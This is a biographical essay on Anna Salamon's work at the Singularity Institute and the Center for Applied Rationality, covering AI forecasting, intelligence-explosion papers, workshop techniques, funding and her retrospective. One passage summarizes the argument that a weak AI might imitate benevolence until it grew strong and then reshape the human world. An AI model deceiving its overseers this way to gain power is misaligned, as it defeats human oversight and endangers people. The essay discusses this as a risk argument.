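# Anna Salamon: from the Singularity Institute to the Center for Applied Rationality

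## Research and recruiting at the Singularity Institute, 2008–2012

Anna Salamon is the president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs residential workshops on thinking and deciding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, also lists Salamon as a director on its *Anna Salamon* page. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) until 2013, and Salamon began working in the field there in 2008. Over the next four years Salamon worked on forecasting, wrote papers and recruited volunteers, and in 2012 co-founded CFAR.

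The Institute's staff worried about existential risk, the risk that humanity would go extinct or permanently and drastically lose its potential. They particularly feared that someone would build a machine far more capable than people before anyone knew how to give it goals that were safe for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known writer, wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that became the core of LessWrong, an online forum that opened in 2009. Salamon posted there as AnnaSalamon and found many of the Institute's volunteers among its readers.

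While recruiting in 2010, Salamon told LessWrong readers that the Institute was not alone in working on the problem, but that the total set of people doing so was "frighteningly small". For comparison, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* that around 400 people (range 200 to 1,000) were working directly on existential risk from AI as of January 2023.

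### The Uncertain Future

Salamon's first large project was about when human-level AI would arrive, a question on which nobody had direct data. Futurists of the time mostly answered it by telling a story. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) objected that the best-known futurists each followed a single scenario, and that Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book gave ranges of dates without probabilities. They also cited psychological research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who had found that even experts place too much confidence in specific scenarios that are easy to picture.

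Their alternative was The Uncertain Future, a web application that takes a user's beliefs as probabilities and calculates the dates they imply. According to the code notes in the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, seven people, including Steve Rayhawk and Salamon, built it mainly in the summer of 2008. The group presented it at a computing and philosophy conference in Spain in July 2009, and the Institute announced its release that December.

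The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* describes the four parts of the questionnaire. The parts cover whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it will take if business goes on as usual, what happens if a nuclear war or other catastrophe interrupts the research, and what happens if some method of boosting human brains speeds the research up. By human-level AI the developers meant a machine broadly equal to a person at solving problems, making plans and pursuing goals. It did not have to be conscious or have a sense of humour.

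Within these parts, the user answers a series of smaller questions, such as how long Moore's law will last (the pattern by which the number of transistors that fit cheaply on a chip doubles about every two years), how much computation a working model of the brain needs, and how likely a nuclear war is. Each entry box has a list of expert opinions beside it, so a user who knows about computers but not about nuclear war can use an expert's estimate for the nuclear war question.

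Every answer in The Uncertain Future is a probability distribution. For most questions the user enters a best guess and a degree of uncertainty, and the program turns these into a log-normal curve, a bell curve drawn over orders of magnitude. The developers chose this curve because, they wrote in the program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is the right description of an unknown quantity that is the product of many independent factors. Suppose a user thinks that a brain model needs 10^16 operations per second, give or take a factor of 100. About two thirds of that user's probability then lies between 10^14 and 10^18. If affordable computing power doubles every two years, getting from the bottom of that range to the top takes a little over thirteen doublings, or about 27 years. Uncertainty about this one quantity therefore spreads the arrival date over a generation, even before the user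 considers wars or software.

The program then combines the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. In the continuous-time version, a variable can change at any moment, and how likely it is to change depends on the current state of the variables that point to it. For example, in a possible history where brain-boosting arrives in 2030, AI research goes faster from then on. The model follows events until human-level AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070, and adds up the probability of each outcome.

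Multiplying the probabilities of a favourite scenario's assumptions can show that the scenario is unlikely. In an example that is not from the paper, a user's preferred scenario needs Moore's law to hold for another two decades, the brain to be easy to model, and the world to avoid a major war. If the user gives each assumption a 60% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three come true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The scenario is unlikely even though the user considers each assumption more likely than not. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many real users likewise found that their "mainline" future held only a minority of their total probability.

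That figure depends heavily on the three assumptions being independent. If they were either all true or all false, the scenario would keep its full 60% probability. The Uncertain Future's developers conceded that people's uncertainties about technology are linked. If a brain model turns out to work only when it copies the brain neuron by neuron, for example, estimates of the necessary hardware and brain scanning should both rise. A user who is too optimistic about one technology is also probably too optimistic about the others. Because the model ignored such links, it gave too little probability to both very early arrival and long stagnation, the cases a planner would most want to know about.

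A LessWrong commenter went further, objecting that users could change the model's parameters but not its structure, and had no way to enter a doubt about the model itself, such as whether the log-normal curve was the right shape. The commenter thought the tool was most useful as a prompt for building a model of one's own. Rayhawk and colleagues themselves wrote that they had frozen one structure in place, and the defence in the developers' FAQ was that "the world doesn't fit into a web app". They described the tool as "an early trial project" and hoped to replace it with a platform on which many people could add and revise parts, but that platform seems never to have appeared. Another LessWrong reader later remarked that the Institute had put a fair amount of work into the site and finished it, but that people had then largely forgotten it.

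Rayhawk and colleagues wrote that the design also lets two people who disagree about AI find the particular components on which they differ and argue about those. CFAR later taught double crux, a conversational method with a similar aim, in which two people look for the beliefs that would change both their minds.

### The intelligence explosion

The Uncertain Future went only as far as the arrival of human-level AI. Salamon wrote about what might happen next in an extended abstract with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and then in a chapter with Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague at the Institute. One possibility was an "intelligence explosion", a term that comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise in intelligence and leave humans far behind.

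In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. They also argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

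Muehlhauser and Salamon were cautious about predicting the date and mostly weighed factors that could change the pace of research. An end to Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries or a social collapse could slow it down, while better algorithms, larger datasets, progress in neuroscience and economic incentive could speed it up. Their time horizon is now out of date, since the chapter spoke of the century and forecasters in 2026 argue about years and decades. The idea of an intelligence explosion has lasted better. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* restates it as a set of feedback loops. In its central example, AI fully automates the research and engineering at leading AI companies and so improves the algorithms behind its own successors.

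*The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) began its case for rapid AI progress with the history of growth. Salamon and Bostrom estimated that in early prehistory, human infrastructure needed about a million years to grow enough to sustain another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it needed two centuries, and the modern world economy grows by that much every ninety minutes. They cautioned that past accelerations do not prove that AI will bring another, but do show that the pace of invention will not necessarily stay the same.

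They then gave four features of software that could make the transition quick:

- A program runs faster on faster hardware, whereas a brain runs at a fixed speed. If the hard part of AI is the software, then by the time someone writes it there may be enough hardware around to run it much faster than a human thinks.
- A program can be copied. Designing the first AI takes research, but the next thousand take only computers.
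- Programmers can edit and test variants of an AI far more quickly than nature produces variants of a scientist.
- Once an AI is better at AI design than the team that built it, each improvement also improves the thing that makes the improvements.

From these four features, Salamon and Bostrom concluded that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff was "comparatively small, although non-negligible". The features are too weak to support this conclusion. They show that a fast takeoff is possible, but its likelihood also depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, which the abstract doesn't estimate. The conclusion also relies heavily on the assumption that software is the bottleneck. If hardware is scarce when human-level AI arrives, the first such systems may be slow, expensive and few. The abstract gives no probabilities, which is odd because Salamon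 had helped build a tool for supplying them two years earlier.

The argument that advanced AI is dangerous starts from the idea that it will tend to optimise, that is, to choose whichever actions best promote some goal. Salamon and Bostrom gave two reasons for this. Optimising systems are useful, so people build them. And a system that pursues a goal will, other things equal, build stronger systems that pursue the same goal, so the tendency sustains itself once it has begun. The goal may be somewhat haphazard, because many different goals can roughly stand in for what the designers want in an early system, and a weak AI with almost any goal would have reason to imitate benevolence until it grew strong. People paved over forests because they had other uses for the land, not because they hated trees, and a powerful optimiser could rearrange the human world for the same kind of reason.

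Both texts discuss the benefits of AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that curing cancer is ultimately a problem of being smart enough to work out how. Salamon and Bostrom closed by asking for technical research on stably human-friendly designs and for social science on how to avoid an arms race in AI development.

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the chapter in a reply in the same volume. He took the passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon describe machines that outclass humans in every field and have no reason to preserve what humans value, and replaced "machines" with "descendants". The worry still made sense, and Hanson considered it an old one. He argued that the faster the world changes, the more each generation lives to see younger, more powerful people with values it dislikes, and that parents have always tried to pass their values on, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon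 wanted more than modest success. They wanted AI with a transparent design and a clearly defined goal, and they wanted progress to slow down until someone knew how to build it. Hanson compared this ambition to political totalitarianism and called its supporters "value totalitarians".

Hanson also doubted that the plan could work, because it required transparent AI to be among the earliest and most efficient kinds. It also required either that every team choose good values, or that the first team to succeed choose them and then stop all the rest, which would concentrate a great deal of power in one place. Hanson's doubt about transparency has so far proved right, because the leading AI systems are large neural networks, and nobody can point to where their goals are written down. The comparison with children is less convincing. A child shares a kind of body, an upbringing and most of its instincts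 with its parents, whereas Salamon and Bostrom feared a mind whose goals came about more or less by accident. Hanson's substitution of one word for another ignores that difference.

### The Visiting Fellows

In the spring of 2009, the Institute began recruiting people to work on arguments of this kind. It posted *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* on LessWrong, directing applications to Salamon for a first screening. Applicants had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. The Institute also hoped they would have at least one strength from a list that ranged from brilliance at mathematics to a knack for getting mundane things done.

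Fifteen LessWrong readers spent that summer in a large house in Santa Clara, California. On 1 December, Salamon (2009) opened the program year-round with *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. The Institute covered room, board and, where necessary, airfare, but paid no stipend. The estimated cost at the time was about $1,000 per fellow per month. Stays in 2010 ran from a week to three months. Fellows could work on decision theory, edit and publicise The Uncertain Future, improve the LessWrong wiki, make popular videos about AI risk, or write papers to start an academic literature on questions such as the speed of an AI takeoff.

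Salamon urged hesitant readers to apply. She wrote that more than one brilliant person had stayed away for fear of not being good enough, and that "that kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it". Several readers replied that an old document by Yudkowsky, about the requirements for joining a team programming a safe AI, had persuaded them that the Institute wanted anyone short of genius only as a donor. Yudkowsky answered that the document needed updating and applied only to that team. He added that Salamon was a more effective cooperator and could work with a much wider range of people than he could. 19 people had emailed, according to an early count in the same thread.

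Two participants in the 2009 summer program described it under Salamon's call for applicants. One, a software developer from Sweden, had spent five weeks of holiday working on The Uncertain Future, on the website for the Institute's annual Singularity Summit, and on papers with the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton. The developer later returned to the house and apparently found a programming job nearby, planning to give away part of the salary and stay close to the Institute's projects. The other had doubted being able to contribute but came anyway, and had since returned as a volunteer to write academic papers. Both recommended the program warmly, but both had chosen to return and were writing under a recruitment notice, and nobody seems to have followed up all fifteen participants.

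Some outsiders questioned this approach. One LessWrong commenter asked why, if the aim was to build safe AI, the Institute recruited from a mostly amateur forum when Google, Intel and IBM were full of professionals. Part of the answer is that the Institute was then doing more writing and arguing than engineering. Notes on the Institute published by Open Philanthropy (2011) describe Salamon and Shulman as trying to get the group's ideas into academic venues, wherever they might fit, to raise its prestige and engage a wider intellectual community. Salamon had co-written an Institute paper on the economics of software minds in 2010, and her chapter with Muehlhauser followed in 2012.

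The recruiting also reflected Salamon's interest in rationality training, which eventually became the focus of her career. The spring 2009 call listed building and testing "useful rationality curricula" among its possible projects. That December, an 18-year-old reader who had recently left school asked which skills to develop to be useful to the Institute one day. Salamon put rationality first, ahead of mathematics, programming and people skills, and divided it into two parts. The first was an unusual ability to weigh evidence fairly in confusing cases and under strong emotion, and the second was the ability to take conclusions seriously enough to feel them and act on them. She warned that readiness to act is an asset only in someone who already weighs evidence well, because most people think badly enough that acting on their abstract conclusions can leave them worse off or make them dangerous.

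The advice assumes that people can learn such things by practice. In "Humans are not automatically strategic", a 2010 LessWrong essay, Salamon wrote that people have goals but do not automatically ask how they would know if they had reached them, look for information that would help, try methods outside their habits, or put most of their effort into whatever works best. They may work at something for years without doing any of this. CFAR set out to teach people to do these things deliberately.

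## Founding CFAR and turning it toward AI safety, 2012–2020

The Singularity Institute tried out rationality training before it had a separate organisation for it. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* begins with an eight-day "minicamp" in May and June 2011 and a Rationality Boot Camp that ran until August. That July the organisers incorporated a nonprofit called the Feynman Foundation, which they renamed the Center for Applied Rationality a year later. The Institute told LessWrong readers that it wanted a spin-off to develop exercises for local meetups, high schools and colleges, and to run bootcamps and seminars.

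Worry about AI was part of the motive for CFAR from the start. In a 2016 *New York Times* article quoted by Rice and Naik, Jennifer Kahn reported that Yudkowsky had found people dismissive of AI risk and bad at thinking about it, and that Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out what to do about this. Salamon's account of the purpose differs slightly from Kahn's, which is about reaching people who were not yet convinced. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon wrote that she worked on CFAR from 2012 to 2020, "initially at Eliezer's suggestion", to provide a community in which people already working on AI risk could feel less alienated from their surroundings.

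CFAR names Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as its founders. Their goals differed, and Salamon later acknowledged that Galef and Smith had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation, one that would teach people to reason without favouring any view of which problem matters most. Salamon recalled that the first minicamps of 2012, held while CFAR was still legally part of the Institute, included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from its official program, but AI safety remained a large part of Salamon's motivation.

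Galef was CFAR's first president, and Salamon was its executive director. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) still described her as executive director in September 2016. At the end of that year Galef stepped down, Salamon became president, and Pete Michaud took over as executive director. Timothy Telleen-Lawton replaced Michaud in February 2018. Rice and Naik and the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* both date Salamon's presidency from 2016, though some accounts give 2021. CFAR's press kit from Telleen-Lawton's time also lists her as president and chair of the board.

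### What the workshops taught

CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, lasted about four and a half days and cost $3,900. Early workshops had roughly 25 participants each, and by 2017 they usually had about 32. Participants lived on site, took classes in particular techniques and tried them on problems from their own lives.

Goal factoring is one of the simpler techniques. Suppose someone spends every Saturday with a running club and resents losing the time. They list what they get from it, such as exercise, fresh air and seeing two friends, and look for a less time-consuming way to get each one, such as cycling to work and inviting the friends to dinner. Then they imagine having made the switch. If they still feel reluctant, the list is probably missing something, and they look for it.

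That last check relies on what CFAR called the inner simulator, the part of the mind that produces expectations without explicit reasoning. The inner simulator can also test plans. Someone who intends to finish a report by Friday imagines that it is Saturday and the report is unfinished, and notices whether this is surprising. If it isn't, they ask what went wrong, and an answer often comes at once ("I spent Thursday answering email"). They adjust the plan and repeat the exercise until failure would surprise them. The technique should work best where a person has long experience of similar situations, and nobody has such experience with superhuman AI.

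Double crux is a method for working through disagreements. Suppose two business partners disagree about hiring a salesperson. One is in favour because they think people who try the product like it, but too few have heard of it. The other is against because they think plenty of people have tried it and most stopped using it. Each would switch sides if the other were right about what happens after people try the product, so that question is a double crux. The partners can look at the usage records instead of arguing about salespeople. The method is less useful when a conclusion rests on many small reasons, since losing any one of them would not overturn it. Salamon adapted the idea into internal double crux, a dialogue between a person's explicit reasoning and their gut expectations.

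CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more in these years, with about 1,900 attendances, counting repeat guests each time. CFAR reported 909 workshop alumni on its website in July 2017.

### The argument of December 2016

On 3 December 2016, Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR had a new mission. The argument went roughly as follows:

- If people invent general AI, it will be an enormously big deal, in much the way that Nick Bostrom describes in the book *Superintelligence*. CFAR cared a great deal about an "existential win", meaning a stable and positive future for humanity.
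- Making AI safe is a research problem, and nobody has solved it. No one yet holds opinions that would produce safe AI if everybody else copied them.
- Bad thinking, by individuals and by groups, holds this work back more than a shortage of people who endorse AI safety or act on it.
- No extremely competent group is handling the problem behind the scenes. The people whom CFAR could most usefully help were AI researchers and students who cared about the question, members of the effective altruism movement (which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good) who were choosing careers, and people seriously interested in how thinking works.

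CFAR would therefore try to improve the thinking of the fairly small number of people working on existential risk. Salamon asked readers whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker with bad rationality skills. She said that "we believe" described how CFAR would act as an organisation, and that individual staff could believe whatever the evidence led them to.

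Salamon's argument depends mostly on the claim about bad thinking, and she gave little evidence for it. An unsolved research problem may need better thinkers, or it may just need more of them. In 2010 Salamon had called the number of people working on the problem frighteningly small, and it was still small in 2016. If the shortage of people limited progress more than bad thinking did, ordinary recruiting would have done more good than training.

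Salamon wanted CFAR to do "Brier boosting" rather than "signal boosting", her term for ordinary recruiting, in which people pick their favourite views on AI safety and get others to adopt them. A Brier score measures the accuracy of a prediction as the squared difference between the probability a person gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Several commenters pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so nobody should want to boost it. One objected more seriously that the score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a chance of 1 in 100 and another gave it 1 in a million. Their Brier scores are about 0.98 and 1.00, almost the same, although the second forecaster was far more wrong. A logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability, gives 4.6 and 13.8, so it would have better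 suited an organisation worried about unlikely catastrophes.

Another commenter doubted that the people best placed to affect AI safety needed CFAR's help, since anyone who has mastered AI has presumably learned to think. Someone replied with Daniel Kahneman's story about writing a textbook on judgment. His team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and took eight. The story shows that experts can fail to use their own expertise. But Kahneman had helped to discover the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take, and the first commenter retorted that if that knowledge didn't protect him, a workshop might not protect anyone else.

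### The dispute over cause neutrality

Many who objected agreed with Salamon about AI. Some told her that AI safety was so important that CFAR should stay cause-neutral, because an explicit focus on AI would put off people the field could use. Salamon replied on 12 December by separating the parts of cause neutrality that CFAR could keep from those it could not.

CFAR would give participants all the information they would want from their own point of view, even when staff thought some of it misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers, whatever their views, and let participants develop their own values and arguments. It would do nothing that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". CFAR would not pretend to have no views. Nor would it give equal attention to every possible use of rationality, because, Salamon wrote, it was too small and would spread itself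 too thin.

The promise about the algorithm is the most demanding of these. Salamon's rule would forbid an instructor from seating a wavering student beside a charming AI researcher at every meal, for example, if this worked only because the student hadn't noticed. But she did not propose any way for outsiders to check whether CFAR kept the rule, and participants would struggle to notice a breach.

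One commenter, who thought AI safety important, had worried that the new mission would increase the pressure to accept the community's consensus on AI instead of thinking the question through. Salamon's commitments made the commenter more supportive, but the commenter still wondered whether two organisations would be better than one. Salamon doubted that there was enough money or staff for a good standalone rationality organisation. She pointed to Convergence, a small project with no position on AI that Galef was about to start under CFAR's auspices to bring people together for double crux conversations. The commenter guessed that there would be enough money and staff within a few years, and thought the general rationality organisation should then keep CFAR's name.

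A donor who worked as a lawyer on homelessness and had attended one of the first minicamps in 2011 made a broader case against the change. The donor argued that if CFAR's staff believed AI risk mattered most, and spent their working hours and most of their social lives with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that conclusion. The staff would also miss methods that other kinds of people might have found. And they would have trouble telling whether anything worked, because AI risk has no equivalent of the global temperature record, which shows climate campaigners and the public how they are doing. The donor was happy for CFAR to run seminars for AI researchers but saw no gain in raising AI risk's share of its effort from half to all. The donor had once hoped that rationality training would produce tycoons, Olympic athletes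 and mayors, and was disappointed with the results after five years.

Another reader replied that the donor had left out a benefit of full commitment. People who know that everyone around them is dedicated to AI safety can make plans that depend on one another, and a partly committed group loses this ability. That is plausible, but a fully committed group is also the closed circle the donor feared.

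Salamon had partly answered the donor's concern under the first post. She said CFAR would keep running general workshops, at least for the time being, and would probably put a similar amount of development work into them, because a varied community improves the art of rationality and keeps it honest, and because CFAR still needed the fees. Rice and Naik count four mainline workshops in 2015 and eight in 2017, so general teaching did not shrink after the announcement. These counts don't show whether the methods taught became narrower.

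Some readers were concerned about CFAR's name. One recent participant had been willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, and found it embarrassing to be associated with AI safety. Others noticed that the title of Salamon's announcement mentioned a new focus "and" AI safety, which was easy to misread as saying that AI safety was the new focus. In response to a complaint about framing, Salamon deleted a note describing CFAR's aim as "explicitly AI Safety", which probably made the announcement less alarming but not clearer. When CFAR put a new mission statement on its website, readers of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* told Salamon that newcomers would not know what "existential risk" meant, and one thought it read more like "Anna's thoughts on CFAR's identity".

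The disappointed lawyer and another small donor both expected to stop donating. The second had long suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes and offered to give more to a neutral organisation if anyone founded one. Salamon doesn't appear to have answered either of them about money, though she told a reader choosing between MIRI and CFAR that both were very good buys that year. CFAR's next annual fundraiser brought in $759,829 against a target of $740,000, so if many small donors left, others more than made up for them.

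In the same exchange, Salamon accepted blame for part of the confusion. She wrote that she had "goofed this up" with Galef and Smith in particular, through poor planning more than deviousness.

### The AI safety programs

CFAR had begun to change before the announcement. In July 2015 it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows program, a nearly three-week course for potential AI safety researchers. At the end of that year, CFAR reported that its teaching had taken on a subtle but very different spin because it was trying to produce AI risk scientists rather than make ordinary people a little more like scientists.

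Also in 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended a grant of $111,757 to CFAR. According to Kumar, the grant was for a 2016 workshop to train 45 of the most promising AI students in the thinking skills most relevant to AI alignment (making sure that an AI's goals match human values), followed by efforts to keep them in touch with the problem and with one another. CFAR argued for the grant on the grounds that even very intelligent people have biases likely to distort their judgment about AI.

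The largest of the new programs was AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which CFAR and MIRI ran together. They held the first workshop in February 2018, seven more that year and many more in 2019. MIRI said the workshops mixed rationality material loosely similar to CFAR's with discussion of AI risk, including forecasting, the main technical problems and possible paths for research. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris wrote that the workshops tried to help participants think about the world more effectively, and that some rationality training was useful and some was not. Salamon later criticised these recruiting workshops.

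According to CFAR's press kit, its introductory workshops remained open to everyone under Telleen-Lawton, but many of its coaching hours went into finding promising mathematicians and programmers and placing them in organisations that worked on existential risk. CFAR said this was because many of its alumni and staff had "come to believe" that such risks were among the best places for clearer thinking to help. That was surely true of some of them, but Salamon had been working on AI risk for four years before CFAR opened.

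### Did the workshops work?

CFAR's main attempt to measure its effect on participants was a longitudinal study of people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Such a study, which follows the same people over time, can show that they changed, but is much worse at showing that a workshop changed them. People often sign up for an expensive course when they are already trying to change something, and they report on themselves to the organisation that taught them.

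Staff also followed up with participants individually. According to one LessWrong commenter, Salamon had described a series of participants who said they had since done several impressive things but didn't know whether the workshop had anything to do with it. Salamon thought the pattern across many such conversations was obviously due to the workshops. She may have been right, but ambitious young people do a lot in a year anyway, and without comparing participants to similar people who didn't attend, it is hard to know how much the workshops contributed.

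CFAR's grant proposal *Metrics and Milestones* promised clear measures of the organisation's success within six months of receiving the money, including participants' satisfaction, their personal effectiveness, and CFAR's influence on their attempts to do good. CFAR was already tracking this influence partly through the big changes of plan that people reported after workshops. This is an awkward measure for an organisation that wanted to spread thinking skills and not opinions, because it counts people who were talked into a career in AI safety but misses those who thought carefully and decided to keep their existing plans.

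The evidence that CFAR helped to staff the field is somewhat better. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had doubts about CFAR's management and saw only limited improvement over two years. It considered the 2015 Summer Fellows program a possible exception, which it understood to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". The program could have done this without teaching participants anything, since three weeks in a house with MIRI's researchers gave the researchers time to assess them as potential hires.

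CFAR's defenders also gave it some credit for the Future of Life Institute. They pointed out that Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, two of the Institute's founders, had attended CFAR workshops, that CFAR alumni volunteered for the Institute, and that its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico helped bring Elon Musk and $10 million to AI safety. If CFAR made even a small contribution to this, it may outweigh all the effects recorded in the participant surveys. But people who already cared about AI risk were especially likely to come to CFAR, and some of them would have met and organised without it.

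### Who paid

Workshop fees covered part of CFAR's budget, and donations and grants covered much of the rest. These are the main grants that Rice and Naik record up to early 2020:

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $111,757 | Workshop for AI students |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 | SPARC, a summer program for high school students |
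| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $1,035,000 | General support over two years |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $340,000 | European Summer Program on Rationality |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 | SPARC and related activities |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | General support over two years |
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $150,000 | Covering a funding shortfall |
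| August 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $110,000 | Grant to CFAR |
| November 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $150,000 | Grant to CFAR |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $375,000 | Exit grant |

Open Philanthropy's six grants total about $3.6 million, a third of it for the summer programs. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money came later, and totaled over $1.6 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

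The 2019 shortfall had little to do with the change of mission. In 2018 CFAR disbanded a volunteer council that had badly handled allegations against a community member. CFAR apologised and decided not to hold a fundraiser that year. The next fundraiser, in the winter of 2019–20, raised $225,552, just over the basic target of $200,000 but far below the stretch goal of $650,000. Open Philanthropy's exit grant was enough for about another year of operations. In June 2020, with the pandemic making residential workshops impossible, CFAR's staff announced a sabbatical to read, learn and decide what to do next.

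## Salamon's account of why CFAR fell short

In 2022, when CFAR had still not resumed its mainline workshops, Salamon told LessWrong readers that it had run into the same problem as nearly every self-help movement since the 1960s. One reader pointed out that she hadn't said what the problem was, and her answer grew into a long post, *Comment reply* (2022). She called it "personal guesswork" and mostly described her own mistakes, because she had not consulted most of the others who had shaped CFAR.

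Salamon thought CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped toward a "real art of rationality", one that helps people get further on hard questions such as AI risk. Instead, it had drifted toward "guessing the student's password", in which a teacher learns which lessons satisfy the students. The phrase adapts Yudkowsky's description of students who learn which words satisfy a teacher without learning what the words mean.

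### How the curriculum drifted

Part of the trouble is that nobody understands minds well enough to predict what happens when people deliberately change their own. Salamon had heard from several adults who had decided as children never to get angry, to avoid being like an angry parent, but had only cut themselves off from their anger. Such mistakes are hard to notice because if a technique damages someone's judgment, they have to use that same judgment to decide whether the technique worked.

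People also have mixed motives for changing minds. Guests might learn CFAR's techniques to seem impressive or to win an instructor's favour, instructors might want influence, and organisations might want recruits whose behaviour they can predict. These motives can be unconscious, and a person working alone can go wrong too. Many people asked for help working more hours on their current goals, with fewer slumps and less downtime. Salamon came to distrust this request because she thought boredom and idle time often let people discover that their goals should change.

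Tests against the outside world might have caught such errors, but CFAR ran too few. Staff kept or dropped a class based on how convinced they were of it, how much students liked it, and whether it seemed to change students in ways the staff approved of. They gave much less weight to whether it helped anyone make lasting progress on an outside problem.

This kind of selection can fail even when everyone is honest. Suppose staff try ten techniques and keep the five that guests like most. If popularity and usefulness are unrelated, the five they keep will on average be no more useful than the five they drop. If some techniques are popular because they make people feel transformed, the curriculum will slowly fill with those.

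Yudkowsky had proposed, as a safeguard, that teachers of rationality should have a serious job or hobby in another field, and that nobody should respect them more for their teaching than for what they achieve there. CFAR did roughly the opposite, since full-time staff did most of its teaching until 2020. Salamon thought most groups would have struggled to do better. Testing a technique on a real problem is slow and may be embarrassing, and an instructor who skips the test can teach livelier classes and attract more attention.

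Salamon had hoped that participants' own goals, such as finishing a degree or speaking better in public, would test reasoning techniques. She later decided that in most areas of life, the easiest way to feel that you are making progress is to get better at influencing other people or yourself. Doing science is a good test of a reasoning technique, while being regarded as a good scientist is only a partial test. Salamon probably distinguished too sharply between gaining influence and testing one's reasoning. Someone who learns to manage a team or repair a friendship can't hide failure behind charm for long, and has to predict how other people will really behave.

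An independent test of reasoning ability could also have helped. One commenter guessed that hardly anyone at CFAR had read the psychologist Keith Stanovich's 2016 work on the subject, and had the impression that many people had looked at the problem briefly, found it hard and moved on.

When a reader asked whether CFAR had applied its own exercise of imagining failure to its long-term goals, Salamon answered, "I wish we had." As far as she remembered, staff had only discussed shorter-term failures, such as running out of money.

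### The pull of AI safety

Salamon had hoped that wanting humanity to survive would force CFAR to find techniques that worked. But it takes years to find out whether a technique has helped make AI safe, if anyone ever does. Staff could see much sooner whether a participant was moving toward a career in AI safety, thought well of CFAR or seemed likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon wrote that she had tried to help people think rather than persuade them. In practice, she often favoured techniques that produced people who looked likely to help with AI risk as she saw it.

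Programs that supported MIRI's research were sometimes an exception, because they showed whether a technique helped with research. One technique that helped was a version of Focusing, a practice developed by the psychologist Eugene Gendlin. CFAR used it to help people notice when a question or concept is slightly off.

Salamon was especially critical of her own conduct at AI Risk for Computer Scientists, workshops run partly to recruit for MIRI. MIRI kept some of its research secret, so she reasoned that participants needed another way to judge how well its people thought, and she set out to impress the participants. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, offered opinions on AI alignment that she could defend, and often kept quiet about views that might look foolish. She also chose classes partly to make the staff seem competent. She had told herself that she was showing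 people true evidence, but she had worked backwards from wanting them to trust her.

An instructor who hides her ignorance to look competent breaks Salamon's 2016 promise not to rely on concealment, because the pretense works only if the audience doesn't know about it. Salamon correctly noted that such "minor deceptiveness" is pretty normal, but CFAR had promised to do better than that.

### Internal double crux

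Her main example was internal double crux, her technique for a dialogue between reasoning and gut feelings. The idea came partly from the way mathematicians read textbooks. A reader can check a proof, accept the theorem and still not see why it has to be true. Mathematicians tend to go back and forth between the proof and their puzzlement until they do see it. Salamon wanted people to be able to do this with other claims they accepted only in words.

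She led many people through a 90-minute exercise called "internal double crux on AI risk", in which participants debated with themselves whether the danger was real, and even whether words such as "AI" referred to anything definite. A participant might argue from explicit reasoning that nothing will stop machines from improving once they reach the human level, then answer from gut feeling that people have often predicted the end of the world and the world has carried on. Either side may contain information that the other lacks, so the participant goes back and forth until they reach a view that the whole person can accept.

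Salamon designed the technique at least partly to improve reasoning. But she featured it prominently at AI Risk for Computer Scientists and the MIRI Summer Fellows program largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. She later guessed that it often let the more verbal part of a person's mind confuse or overpower the rest, even when the verbal part was wrong.

She illustrated this with a participant she called Bob, who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After an internal double crux session with Salamon, Bob happily reported no longer being very worried about burning out again. Bob went back to AI safety work and burnt out badly again about a year later.

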